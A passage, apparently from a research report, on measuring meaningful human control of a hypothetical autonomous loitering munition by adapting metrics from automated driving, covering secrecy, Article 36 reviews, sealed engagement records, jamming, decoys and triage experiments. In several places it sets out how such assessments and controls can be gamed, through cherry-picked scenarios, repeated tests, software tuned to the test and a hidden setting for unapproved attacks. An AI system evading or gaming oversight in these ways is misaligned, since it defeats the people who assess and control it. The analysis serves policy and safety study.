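| Government minister | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Highest | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The published rule takes the highest score in each column, which gives

Tracing score = min(5, 4, 5, 5) = 4

The corrected rule combines each person's scores first:

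Corrected tracing score = min(5, 4, 2) = 2

The published rule counts both the developer's expertise and the commander's sense of responsibility in the munition's favor. But the developer thinks that what happens in war is the army's responsibility, and the commander would accept blame for a failure he could not foresee. This is nearly the same problem as in the case of the programmers and the commanders, and the published rule would not detect it.

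The table also suggests training as a remedy. If training raised the commander's understanding from 2 to 4, the corrected score would rise to 4. Training the operator to the same level would raise the score only to 3, because the operator feels less responsible.

But the defence ministry could also raise the corrected total to 4 by persuading the developer to take more responsibility, if that raised her score for moral responsibility from 1 to 4. She would still have no idea where the army will send the munition. Kwik's first step, which separates knowledge of the weapon, the area and how the two interact, could prevent this if the assessor rated all three and used the lowest score for aspect C. The developer might then score 5 for the weapon but 0 for the area, so her new sense of responsibility would leave the total at 2.

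Kwik argues that a commander can make up for a poor understanding of a weapon by restricting it more tightly. That wouldn't work in the cascade, because the lowest score determines the total. If the commander cut the flight to ten minutes and had soldiers close the roads into the area, the total would still be 2.

Both approaches can be right if the assessor rates a particular mission instead of the munition in general. The commander may have little idea what the munition would do over a town, but be able to predict quite well what it will do during ten minutes over fields that soldiers have closed off. The commander's score for understanding could then be 4 on this mission and 2 on most others. A single score for the munition would not show that difference, just as a single score for a car would not show what happens when it leaves its operational design domain.

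However, limits may not always be able to compensate for a commander's lack of understanding. Kwik cites his earlier work with Tom van Engers, in which they argued that a weapon too opaque for its commander to understand could not lawfully be used at all. On that view, understanding needs its own minimum, whatever the mission.

### How much control would be enough?

The ministry can tell from a corrected score of 2 what to improve, but not whether it may use the munition in the meantime. The Delft theory does not set a threshold for use. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* argues that the concept has yet to provide a clear and enforceable standard for autonomous weapons. Ekelhof (2019) had already remarked in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that the idea gained support although nobody knew what it meant.

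The UN weapons talks have not adopted a measured degree of control either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that their review conference in November 2026 gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates chose "develop" because some objected to "negotiate". NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) adds that the decision creates no new restrictions and leaves the question of human judgment unresolved.

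Diplomats could also regulate control without a score. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules, which Calvert summarises. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part states what a human has to do. For instance, a rule could require the operator to approve every strike if the munition is over a town, but only to supervise the munition over open sea.

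An inspector could check such a rule more easily than a cascade score, because the operator either had to approve the strike or did not. The rule would not guarantee that the operator understood what they were approving, but the cascade could help with that by rating the people to whom the rule gives a task.

### Where the comparison with driving ends

Heikoop and colleagues could count what automation demands of drivers because new drivers in Europe have to master much the same skills and rules. There is no international test for launching a loitering munition. An army could write its own list, covering the operator's handling of the video and the commander's knowledge of the sensor, and count how many items each version of the munition adds or removes. But each army would start from what it already considered adequate, so two armies could not compare their results.

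Current practice isn't an obvious baseline either. If the standard were the control Ekelhof's F-16 pilot has over a bomb, an operator who can see the target on video and abort the attack might easily exceed it.

Calvert discusses proposals to certify weapons and the people who oversee them, which would supply some of what is missing. Skeete suggests that a senior person first make the strategic decision and then deploy a system that is better than humans at engaging targets, but admits that nobody has worked out how to certify that a system is better. Engineers lack established methods for finding cases where a weapon attacks when it should hold fire or fails to attack when it should.

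Some of the simulator measurements would carry over more directly. The munition has no steering wheel on which to measure opposing torques, but an army could stage failures and record how many attacks the operator aborts and how quickly. As with a car, it would have to interpret a lack of disagreement cautiously, because the operator may have stopped checking.

The equations for overtaking a cyclist transfer badly to weapons because they trade off safety against travel time. Under Calvert and Mecacci's rule, the level of safety required falls the longer the car waits. If flight time replaced travel time, the level of civilian safety required for a strike would fall as the munition circled. In the 39th minute it might accept a strike that it had rejected in the tenth, although nothing on the ground had changed.

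Military advantage would be a better counterpart to travel time, since the law requires commanders to compare it with the expected harm to civilians. But the car's equation uses seconds and metres, and the advantage of destroying a radar has no unit, so a number for it would only record how much the commander valued it.

The simulated car also improved by learning from its mistakes over 200 encounters. With the munition, one such mistake could kill a farmer. Kwik notes that commanders may want to switch off learning during a mission, because it makes a weapon less predictable. If they did, the part of the tracing score that rises with the machine's experience would measure learning that the commander had switched off.

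The causal responsibility metric by George and colleagues cannot distinguish a lawful strike from an unlawful one, because a weapon is supposed to leave its target no safe move, which is a score of 1. The metric could still be informative about bystanders. If a shepherd near the radar has ten safe paths while the munition circles but only two once it dives, the dive scores 0.8, and the commander could compare that with the score for an attack from another direction.

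Suryana and colleagues' method for scoring manoeuvres is the hardest to transfer, because it assumes that everybody affected has interests worth serving. For the munition, the parties might be the commander, the civilians nearby and the soldiers operating the radar:

| | Commander | Civilians | Radar crew | Equal weights | Crew left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.63 | **0.95** |
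| Hold fire | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **0.73** | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the munition holds fire. This result comes from treating an attack as a traffic problem, and although some people would welcome it, it would rule out many attacks that the law permits. Giving the crew no weight makes the munition fire, but it also makes the balance function multiply both totals by zero. The function would then give a lawful attack on soldiers the same score as an attack on a market.

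An assessor could drop the balance function and include only people whom the law protects. But the munition would have to identify them before it could calculate anything, and telling civilians from soldiers is one of the abilities the assessment is supposed to test. If its software mistook a farmer for a member of the radar crew, the calculation would exclude him, and a strike that killed him could still get a perfect score.

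## What would military secrecy keep assessors from measuring?

The hypothetical munition was scored on the assumption that an assessor could question the commander, read the orders and test the weapon. Few people outside an army could do any of this. Researchers who study cars also face secrecy, but they can get around much of it because anyone can buy a car and drivers are free to talk.

### What carmakers have to report

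In the United States, companies must report certain crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to systems at SAE level 2 and above. A company has five days to report a crash if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

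NHTSA intends to publish nearly everything on the form. A company may ask it to withhold only three answers from the public, all of which NHTSA still sees: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash.

An assessor of control would badly want these answers. The written account may explain what the car responded to. The domain was an issue in the Benavides lawsuit. Without the version, nobody can tell whether two crashes involved the same software.

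According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla withholds all three answers in nearly all its reports on driver assistance, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their written accounts. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, openly campaigns against Tesla's practice. Its reporters have also matched the town, time and speed in each report to local news to find out how much the remaining answers reveal. When a man in Clute, Texas, died after his car left the road, police described a possible medical episode. Tesla also reported that driver assistance had been engaged at 104 mph. That is important, but it doesn't explain why the car left the road, so an assessor still couldn't score tracking.

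Withholding crash accounts can also conceal who was driving. Electrek (2026) reports that in May 2026 Tesla released the accounts of all 17 crashes in its robotaxi service. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two in which a remote operator was driving. Before May, an outsider filling in the evaluation cascade could have rated the safety monitor in the car and Tesla's designers without realising that remote operators sometimes drove. Outsiders still can't calculate how often remote operators crash, because Tesla does not disclose how often they take over.

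### What states publish about weapons

The closest counterpart for weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The officials who carry out these reviews need much of the information that the driving metrics require. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that they must be able to understand how a weapon works, how its developers trained it and how it performed in tests.

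More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan quotes a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. He concludes that many of the others probably don't meet their obligation.

Even states that conduct reviews don't have to publish the results. They must share their review procedures with other parties to the protocol, but not their findings, according to a 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Six states had made their procedures available by then. In at least four of them, freedom of information laws cover the reviewers' decisions, with exemptions for national security.

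States have slowly become more open about their weapons reviews. SIPRI (2017), a peace research institute in Stockholm, used a questionnaire to describe the procedures of nine countries. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group that shares the provision's name, observed that states calling for more transparency had so far focused on procedures. At a 2025 meeting in Geneva, summarised in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), government experts again shared their national practices voluntarily. The public can therefore learn that Belgium's review committee includes a military doctor, but usually not what the committee thought of a particular weapon.

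This secrecy has commercial motives as well as security ones. Some states argue that legal reviews might compromise their arms exports, according to a speaker at an event the ICRC reported on. Tesla's argument for secrecy is also commercial.

### The inputs one by one

| Input | Cars | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Traffic law is public, and researchers can ask drivers what they want | The law of armed conflict is public, but armies usually keep current rules of engagement and plans secret |
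| People and their training | Driving test standards are public, but companies reveal less about their own staff | Some review procedures are public, but rarely the names or training records of the people behind an attack |
| Interface and software | Researchers can buy or rent many cars and try the interface, but not read the code | Researchers generally can't buy an armed munition to test |
| Telemetry | Researchers can record their own, but companies keep most of theirs | The army and the manufacturer hold it |
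| Incident records | US companies must report crashes, with up to three answers withheld | Article 36 contains no duty to report what a weapon later does |
| Interviews | Drivers can volunteer | Soldiers may need permission and often can't discuss operations |

When data about a car is secret, researchers often collect their own. Suryana and colleagues interviewed Tesla's customers without needing the company's files, and George and colleagues generated their own steering data in a simulator. A researcher could build a simulator for the munition too, but would have to guess what its sensor fails to detect and what its operator sees on the screen.

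Researchers can interview soldiers, and Ekelhof's sources could describe how armed forces usually choose targets. But to score the munition, an assessor would also have to know what one commander understood about one weapon on a particular day.

A foreign buyer may know more about a weapon than the citizens of the country that makes it. The ICRC guide advises states to conduct their own reviews of weapons they buy, and to obtain all the relevant data from the seller first. But Buchan points out that the developers of neural networks can't always explain why these systems act as they do, so even the seller lacks some of the information an assessor wants.

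### Why the rules of engagement matter most

Suppose an army lets outsiders watch five trials of the munition, with dummies standing in for civilians, but doesn't tell them its rules of engagement. Under those rules, the munition must hold fire if a civilian is closer to the target than a set distance, and should otherwise strike. The outsiders know that there is a limit, but not whether it is 30, 50 or 100 metres.

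| Nearest civilian | What the munition does | Limit of 30 m | Limit of 50 m | Limit of 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Holds fire | Right | Right | Right |
| 40 m | Holds fire | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 60 m | Strikes | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 80 m | Strikes | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 120 m | Strikes | Right | Right | Right |
| **Tracking score** | | **4 out of 5** | **5 out of 5** | **3 out of 5** |

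The outsiders can't score tracking even with complete information about the munition's behaviour. They could infer from the trials that the limit lies between 40 and 60 metres, but then they would be using the munition's behaviour as the standard for judging it, so any munition with a consistent limit would get a perfect score, even if a programming mistake had caused that limit.

Assessors can fill part of this gap with public law. A strike on a crowded market with nothing military nearby would be wrong under any lawful rules, so an outsider could count it as a failure. But where the law lets the army choose how much civilian harm to accept, an outsider needs to know what the army chose in order to judge the strike.

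Legal reviewers may have added their own conditions, since they can approve a weapon for use only in certain ways. The ICRC guide recommends putting such restrictions into the rules of engagement or standard operating procedures. If the reviewers considered the munition safe over farmland but not over towns, their most useful finding could end up in a document that outsiders can't read.

Armies have a good reason to keep such rules secret. If an enemy learned that the limit was 50 metres, it could park its radar 40 metres from a school. Publishing the rule would make the assessment possible but put the children in more danger.

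Carmakers keep some of their reasons secret too. The public knows about Uber's decision on emergency braking because the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash. But an outsider can usually judge a car without knowing the manufacturer's reasons, because traffic law is public and everyone knows a car should avoid hitting people.

### Insiders, cleared auditors and everyone else

An army's own reviewers could obtain almost every input to the metrics. The ICRC guide recommends giving them the power to request any additional information and to order tests. But they lack independence, because a captain may have to score a general 1 out of 5 for understanding a weapon the general has just bought.

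Secrecy can also cause trouble inside an army, because clearance to read one secret file doesn't cover all the others. The developer may not be allowed to know where the army will send the munition, and the commander may not be allowed to see the detailed test results for its sensor. Neither would then understand what the munition will do on a real mission. A low tracing score would be correct, and the army could raise it by letting the commander read the test results.

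An independent body with security clearance could compare the munition's behaviour with the actual rules. NHTSA has a similar role with Tesla, whose confidential data it can use to decide whether to investigate a defect. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that Tesla answered the agency's 2025 questions about its robotaxi service in meetings, and that no public version of the answers was available. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep data about eight reported incidents confidential.

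Weapons reviews offer modest precedents. Belgium and Norway allow their committees to call in outside experts, and Sweden's review body has included weapons researchers and a lawyer from the foreign ministry. These people advise a government on whether a weapon is legal, but they don't audit how well its soldiers control it. An auditor would also need protection from the army it audits. If the ministry can withdraw an auditor's clearance after a bad report, or choose which files to hand over, a good report is weak evidence. The auditors could at least publish how many documents they requested and how many they received, which would reveal no military secrets.

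Other states and the public get the least information about an army's tests. Allies could come to get more, because testing autonomous weapons is expensive. Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, sees the expense as a strong incentive for states to share information about reviews. But an ally wants to save money on tests, while a rival wants to know whether the munition will hold fire near its villages. The army has the least reason to show its tests to the rival, which also has the least reason to believe a score it can't check.

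### Publishing the method but not the inputs

A defence ministry could publish its scoring method with the final score and keep everything else secret. Readers need to know which rule the ministry used, because the published and corrected rules of the evaluation cascade gave the munition different tracing scores. If the ministry also published the individual ratings without names, anyone could check the calculation.

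But nobody outside could check whether the commander deserved a 4 for understanding. The ministry would also have little reason to publish a 1, since an enemy would learn from it that the army doesn't understand its own weapon. Most published scores would then be high, and a reader couldn't tell whether the army's other weapons had scored badly or nobody had assessed them.

### Standard scenarios and favourable ones

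In a standard test, assessors can write practice rules, so the army doesn't have to reveal its real ones. On the first day, the army might have to hold fire if civilians are within 50 metres, and on the second day, within 100 metres. If the commander, the operator and the munition follow both rules, observers have seen the system's behaviour change with a human reason, which is what tracking requires. They would not learn whether the army's real rules are acceptable.

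The result depends heavily on who chooses the scenarios. Suppose the munition correctly holds fire in 99% of trials over open fields and 70% of trials over towns. The expected overall rate is about 96% if 90 of 100 trials take place over fields, but about 73% if 90 take place over towns. A ministry could publish the first figure without lying. Reporting the results for fields and towns separately would prevent this, although a ministry could still choose an unusually empty town.

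A ministry could also repeat a test until it got a good result. If the munition fails in 5% of trials, it has about a 21% chance of passing 30 trials in a row. Over ten rounds of 30 trials, the chance of at least one perfect round is about 91%. If the ministry published only that round, readers couldn't know about the other nine. Independent assessors would have to register every trial in advance and count them all.

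They should also choose the scenarios only after the army has handed over the final software. Otherwise, developers could tune the munition to the test. Volkswagen went further and programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them.

Even a fair test applies only to the software the assessors tested. A weapon whose operator approves each target in the test may be able to attack without approval in war. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that the change could be as simple as switching a software setting. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that no such setting exists, and think states would find the attempt far too intrusive. They therefore propose reviewing attacks after they happen.

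### Sealed engagement records

Gubrud and Altmann wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots. Their proposal would support a treaty requiring a human to select every target and decide on every attack. The proposal relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Changing a single bit of a file produces a different hash, but the hash doesn't reveal what the file contains.

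1. The operator's console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores a hash of this record and the time of the order.
3. The state keeps the record, and inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes.
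4. If there is evidence that a weapon attacked without human control, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the hash.

A second glass box on the weapon records the time of firing, so that inspectors can check that the order came first. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann combine such safeguards with routine inspections and each state's own intelligence to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile.

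The proposal would work well against a state that wanted to edit a recording after a scandal, but it protects secrets less well than Gubrud and Altmann suggest. The inspectors' database contains the time of every order, so somebody who broke into it would learn how often the state attacks and when, not find only gibberish as they write. They also want a state to be able to reveal selected details. A single hash doesn't allow that, because blacking out one face in the video changes the hash. The box would have to hash each part of the record separately and add a random number to short entries such as "50 metres". Otherwise an inspector could hash every likely distance until one matched.

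The seal adds little for tracing. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. An operator could also approve every target by reflex and still leave a perfect record, because even video of the commander's own hand on the switch wouldn't show what she understood. Steering data had the same limitation for drivers.

The hypothetical munition would need a different record, because it strikes without an order from its operator. Their treaty would prohibit it for that reason. If a state used it under a looser agreement, the record would have to include what the sensor detected and whether the operator had a working connection and time to abort. The munition would also have to transmit its hashes before impact, which would destroy the box on board.

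A record of the attack still wouldn't contain the reasons an assessor needs to score tracking. But a state could seal its rules of engagement in the same way, by giving inspectors a hash of them before an operation begins. It could reveal the rules years later, when they were no longer sensitive, or earlier to a cleared inquiry. The hash would prove that nobody had changed the 100-metre limit to 50 metres after the munition struck 60 metres from a family.

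The inspectors would have to accept only one sealed set of rules at a time and log every change, because a state that sealed several versions could later reveal the most convenient one. The inspectors would also need evidence from the soldiers that they had received the same rules the state sealed.

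## Which assumptions of the driving metrics fail in combat?

Even an auditor who could read every military file would struggle to score the hypothetical munition. The driving metrics rely on conditions that roads usually provide and combat often takes away:

| Assumption | Example of a measure that needs it |
|---|---|
| The machine meets many similar situations | The knowledge score in the 2020 overtaking model, which rises with every cyclist |
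| Somebody soon discovers each mistake | The capacity score in the same model, which counts bad encounters |
| Other people don't try to deceive the machine | Failure rates from tests |
| The operator stays connected | Reaction times and takeovers |
| People know the operating limits in advance | Any score that applies only inside an operational design domain |
| There is time to understand and intervene | The evaluation cascade's rating for understanding and use |
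| The product stays the same | Any score carried over from an earlier test |

### Mistakes that nobody counts

The simulation of the car and the cyclist always recorded when the cyclist had moved into the car's path, but an army may not know what it has hit. On 29 August 2021, a US drone destroyed a car in Kabul because the military believed its driver was preparing an attack. The top US general called the strike righteous. After journalists investigated, the military admitted on 17 September that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A count of bad strikes made before that admission would have left this one out.

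The mistake was easier to discover than many would be, because reporters could visit the site and talk to the family. An army may have only pictures from the air if the enemy holds the ground. The hypothetical munition also destroys its own camera when it strikes.

With the published parameters, capacity in the 2020 model is the share of encounters that went well. If the munition has made ten strikes and two were wrong, its capacity is 0.8, but the model gives 0.9 if the army discovers only one of the two errors.

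The missed mistake would also affect the machine's later behavior, because the simulated car's required safety score falls as its tracing score rises. After ten encounters and an eight-second wait, the required safety score is 0.40 if the car has recorded two bad encounters, but 0.35 if it has recorded only one. A weapon with the same rule would therefore operate with a lower safety requirement if a mistake went unnoticed than if it had been recorded.

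Undercounting can also reverse a comparison. Suppose two armies have each made 100 strikes:

| | Wrong strikes | Discovered | Correct capacity | Recorded capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army A | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Army B | 30 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Army B makes three times as many mistakes but gets the better score because it investigates less or fights where it can't investigate. If a ministry rewarded high capacity scores, its officers would have a reason to avoid investigating.

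The model counts every encounter as good unless someone recorded it as bad. An accurate count would need a third category for unknown results. Suppose the army has made ten strikes and confirmed that five were right and one was wrong, but doesn't know about the other four. Capacity is then between 0.5 and 0.9. That range is too wide to be of much use, but it shows that the ministry needs better information about its strikes before it can conclude anything about the munition.

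The knowledge score has a similar flaw. The model would count a strike as experience even when the crew doesn't know the result and so learns very little about how well the munition makes decisions. This problem can arise even in a large war, where an army may launch thousands of munitions and encounters needn't be scarce.

### Opponents who choose the test

An enemy has every reason to study a munition's software to find out how to fool it, whereas cyclists may sway unpredictably but don't study a car's software for that purpose. The enemy also influences where the munition has to work. If it learned that the munition held fire correctly in 99% of trials over fields but only 70% over towns, as in the earlier example, it could move its radars into towns. The army should then expect the munition to hold fire correctly only 70% of the time, however representative its trials had been.

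*Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control over AI based systems* (van Diggelen, 2019) describes a naval scenario in which small boats approach a warship. To the crew, some are probably fishing boats, another is probably a fast attack craft, and something in the air is probably a drone. Van Diggelen, who works at TNO, a Dutch applied research institute that advises the defence ministry, describes the situation as unpredictable, manipulative and time-critical, with too much information to take in.

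Opponents also change their methods, and a running average reflects the change slowly. Suppose the munition has made 100 strikes, five of them wrong, so its capacity is 0.95. Then the enemy introduces a good decoy, and five of the next ten strikes go wrong. Even if the army discovers every mistake, capacity only falls to 0.91, although the munition is now wrong half the time. An assessor could score just the last ten strikes, but then each chance mistake would lower the score by 0.1.

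A human operator may offer little protection against a deceived machine. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a student thesis, participants decided which patients should get scarce care in a pandemic, with advice from either a biased or an unbiased program, and did not correct for the bias. This is only indirect evidence about decoys, because nobody was trying to trick the participants and the program gave no explanations. The munition's operator would have a further disadvantage because she sees the area through the munition's own camera, so a decoy that fools the software may also fool her. She could therefore catch a much larger share of ordinary software errors in a test than of deceptions in war.

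### When the link fails

The driving metrics assume that the driver stays connected to the steering wheel, but a drone operator can lose the radio link to the drone. In Ukraine both armies jam each other's drones, and both have used some drones that can finish an attack by themselves after the link fails. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that winning such a war requires dominating the electromagnetic spectrum, which carries the radio links. The two sides can't both dominate it at once, so an assessor shouldn't assume that the operator will have a working connection.

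In the hypothetical test with civilians near the radar, the operator aborted 15 of the 20 attacks that the software got wrong. Her contribution shrinks with the link:

| Operator's link | Software holds fire | Operator aborts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Works half the time | 80 | 7.5 | 87.5 |
| Never works | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The system wrongly attacks in 5 trials out of 100 with a working link and in 20 without one. An army that tested it at home, on a range without jamming, would report that it avoids wrongful attacks 95% of the time. The true figure could be close to 80% during the most important attacks, because an enemy is likely to jam hardest around whatever it most wants to protect, such as its radar.

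Lost links also distort measurements taken during operations. When an operator loses the link, no reaction time is recorded, so the average leaves her out. The records could show operators responding within two seconds even if a third of the munitions dived with nobody watching. An assessor would have to report the share of attacks without a link alongside the average.

Tracking also becomes harder to define. If the commander calls off the attack because of a ceasefire, a munition can respond only if its link still works. Otherwise it can only follow the commander's reasons as they stood when the link broke, so it may carry out its original orders perfectly and still kill people the commander no longer wants to kill.

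*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), a report by a research group of NATO's science organisation (STO), therefore distinguishes real-time control from prior control. One of its scenarios features an armed ground robot in a tunnel, where an operator could lose contact even without jamming. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) at TNO agree that people can keep some control in such cases, by defining in advance when and how the technology may act. This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but it means takeovers and reaction times no longer measure the control that matters, so an assessor would have to examine the instructions given in advance instead.

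People can write good instructions only if they know the machine's operating limits. A carmaker can restrict its automation to an operational design domain, such as motorways in dry weather, and a car that reaches the edge of that domain can usually slow down and stop. A commander can check the weather and the map before launch, but doesn't know whether the enemy will start jamming 20 minutes later, when the munition is in the air and can't stop. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether it should then continue, return or crash into an empty field, and the assessor has to test that choice too.

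### Triage against the clock

Armies rarely publish tests of their own operators, so much of the public evidence on control under pressure comes from simulated hospitals and fires. TNO simulated a hospital that runs out of beds during a pandemic. Participants send each patient to intensive care, to a ward or home, while untreated patients get worse. Like choosing targets, the task involves making life-and-death decisions with a machine's help and too little time.

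Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tested it on seven healthcare professionals. Each assessed 16 patients alone and then 16 more with each of three programs, always in the same order:

- The program gave advice, and the professional decided.
- The program took the easier patients and left the morally difficult ones to the professional, who could change this division.
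- The program decided everything, using the professional's answers to a questionnaire about which patients deserve priority. The professional could only watch.

The programs offered explanations, but the professionals hardly read them. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Afterwards they still rated the explanations as useful. An assessor who asked only whether a weapon offers its operator explanations, or whether operators like them, could conclude that an operator understands the weapon even if she has never had time to read them.

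They also misjudged where the advice came from. When it differed from their own opinion, many took this as a sign to change their decision, and one reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best." Van der Waa and colleagues had based the advice on the choices of ten people without medical expertise, who had assumed unlimited beds. Under the tracing condition, these professionals accepted their responsibility but did not understand the system. An assessor using the cascade would discover this only by checking their knowledge of the program instead of asking whether they felt informed.

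The professionals felt least in control and least responsible in the round where the program decided everything. Van der Waa and colleagues connect this with delay, because the questionnaire influenced decisions only later. If delay is the cause, prior control over weapons could have the same effect, since a commander who sets limits before launch also influences decisions only later. But the professionals in this round also had no way to overrule the program, and the round always came last, when they may have been tired. With seven participants, the study can't separate these explanations.

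Van den Bosch and colleagues ran a larger version with 21 participants, none of them from the medical field. This time the three rounds with a program came in random order. They also measured control in three ways:

| Type of control | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Participants' own ratings of their control and of their decisions | No clear difference between the rounds |
| Normative | Share of decisions that followed the triage guidelines, as judged by a medical expert | 54% overall, with clear differences |
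| Moral | Agreement between decisions and the participant's stated values | About zero in every round |

Participants followed the guidelines most often when they divided the patients with the program, and least often when they worked alone. When the program decided everything, the result was not clearly better than when they worked alone. But participants rated their control about the same in every round. Their ratings were therefore a poor measure of what the team was doing, just as drivers in the Delft simulator could feel more in control when they reacted late.

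The measure of moral control failed. Participants had said beforehand whether age, gender, marital status or profession should count, but their answers were unrelated to their decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their questionnaire was unsuitable. They still conclude that the three measures offer a practical way to assess meaningful human control. The results support this only weakly, because just one of the three measures distinguished between the designs.

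Even the successful measure needs careful interpretation. There were too few beds to follow the guidelines for every patient, so the 54% is less poor than it looks. Some participants deliberately broke the guidelines by sending a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward, which kept an intensive care bed free for somebody worse and let them follow the guidelines more often overall. Scoring each decision separately would count this foresight as a mistake. Anyone assessing weapons should likewise judge an operator against what was possible in the situation, and ask why she departed from the rules.

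Neither experiment compared a hurried round with a calm one, so neither measured how much control people lose per second of lost time. But both showed that people skip explanations and trust advice too readily when patients arrive fast. Running the same round at two speeds would be a simple way to measure how much of this comes from the hurry.

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 participants fought simulated fires with programs that decided who should make each moral decision. Meaningful human control, trust in the program's morals and agreement with the program were all higher when it was less autonomous. This fits the preferences of the healthcare professionals. But a less autonomous machine leaves more decisions to people, which helps only as long as they can keep up with them.

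A score from a test with one munition would be far too high for an operator who watches four. Suppose each munition gives its operator ten seconds' warning before it strikes, and she needs four seconds to judge each case. She has enough time if she watches one munition, but if she watches four and they all dive at once, she can judge only two. In the test with civilians, she would then abort on average 7.5 of the 20 wrong attacks instead of 15, which is as bad as losing the link half the time.

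For the most extreme cases, TNO's researchers propose that people exercise control earlier. In a saturation attack, an enemy sends so many weapons at once that people can't respond to each. According to *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023), people can then reliably align the machine with their values "before-the-loop", by giving it a model of those values that it can interpret. The position paper adds that this approach is still being researched, and TNO's triage experiment gives reason for caution. The autonomous program in that experiment used this kind of model, built from a questionnaire that did not predict what the program's users would do.

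TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* reports that the institute has a laboratory test that can measure the degree of human control. If the triage results are typical, the most dependable measure in such a test is whether the team followed the rules. But participants at a NATO STO symposium on information warfare still called for robust metrics of meaningful human control.

### A weapon that changes between tests

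Carmakers also update their software, but updates have to come faster in a war. When the enemy finds a way to jam or fool a drone, its makers and users have to respond quickly, perhaps with a different radio, camera or program. The AI handbook from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, lists testing, validation and certification among the difficulties of military AI, especially for systems that adapt.

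If the army changes the munition every two weeks and has time for 30 trials of each version, it cannot rule out a failure rate of almost 10% for any version, even if every trial succeeds. After 20 weeks it would have the 300 trials needed to lower that limit to about 1%, but it could combine them only if none of the updates affected when the munition strikes, and a new camera almost certainly would.

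The army could repeat a fixed set of trials after every change and examine only the new parts in detail. This would catch frequent failures but could easily miss rare ones. Changes to the people also matter. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the NATO report treats control as part of a complex socio-technical system rather than as a simple attribute. If that is right, replacing an experienced operator with a recruit changes the system, and the old score no longer applies even if the munition is unchanged.

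### What exercises and limits can restore

A defender of the metrics could reply that roads don't meet these assumptions either. Fatal crashes are rare. In the United States a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving, so a company's cars would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. Some people also interfere with automated cars. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Engineers still assess automated cars, partly by recreating rare events in simulators and on test tracks.

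Exercises are a good answer to the feedback problem, because the organisers know what was in every field and can count every mistake. They can also measure how well the army finds its own mistakes. After each mock strike, the soldiers who assess damage would judge the result from the pictures they would have in war, and the organisers would compare that judgment with what actually happened.

Suppose these soldiers discover half of the wrong strikes in the exercise. If the army later discovers one mistake in ten real strikes, an assessor can estimate that there were two and lower the capacity score from 0.9 to 0.8. This correction is rough, because if there were two mistakes, the army would have a one in four chance of finding neither, and the assessor would then estimate that there were none. The correction also assumes that mistakes are as easy to find in war as in the exercise.

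Exercises help less with the assumption that opponents are honest. The organisers could appoint a team to play the enemy and reward it for every wrong strike it provokes. That would be a much harder test than a list of standard scenarios, but the team would know only its own tricks, so its success rate is best read as a minimum for what a determined enemy could achieve.

Limiting flight time can reduce the chance that the operator loses the link. Suppose the enemy has a 2% chance of starting to jam in each minute and doesn't stop once it starts. The operator then has an 82% chance of still being connected after ten minutes, but only 45% after 40 minutes. In the test with civilians, the whole system would hold fire about 92% of the time at the end of a ten-minute flight and 87% at the end of a 40-minute one. A short flight also leaves less time for the commander's orders to become outdated.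 A real enemy wouldn't jam at a steady rate, however. The munition would also find fewer radars in ten minutes, so the commander would give up some effectiveness for more control.

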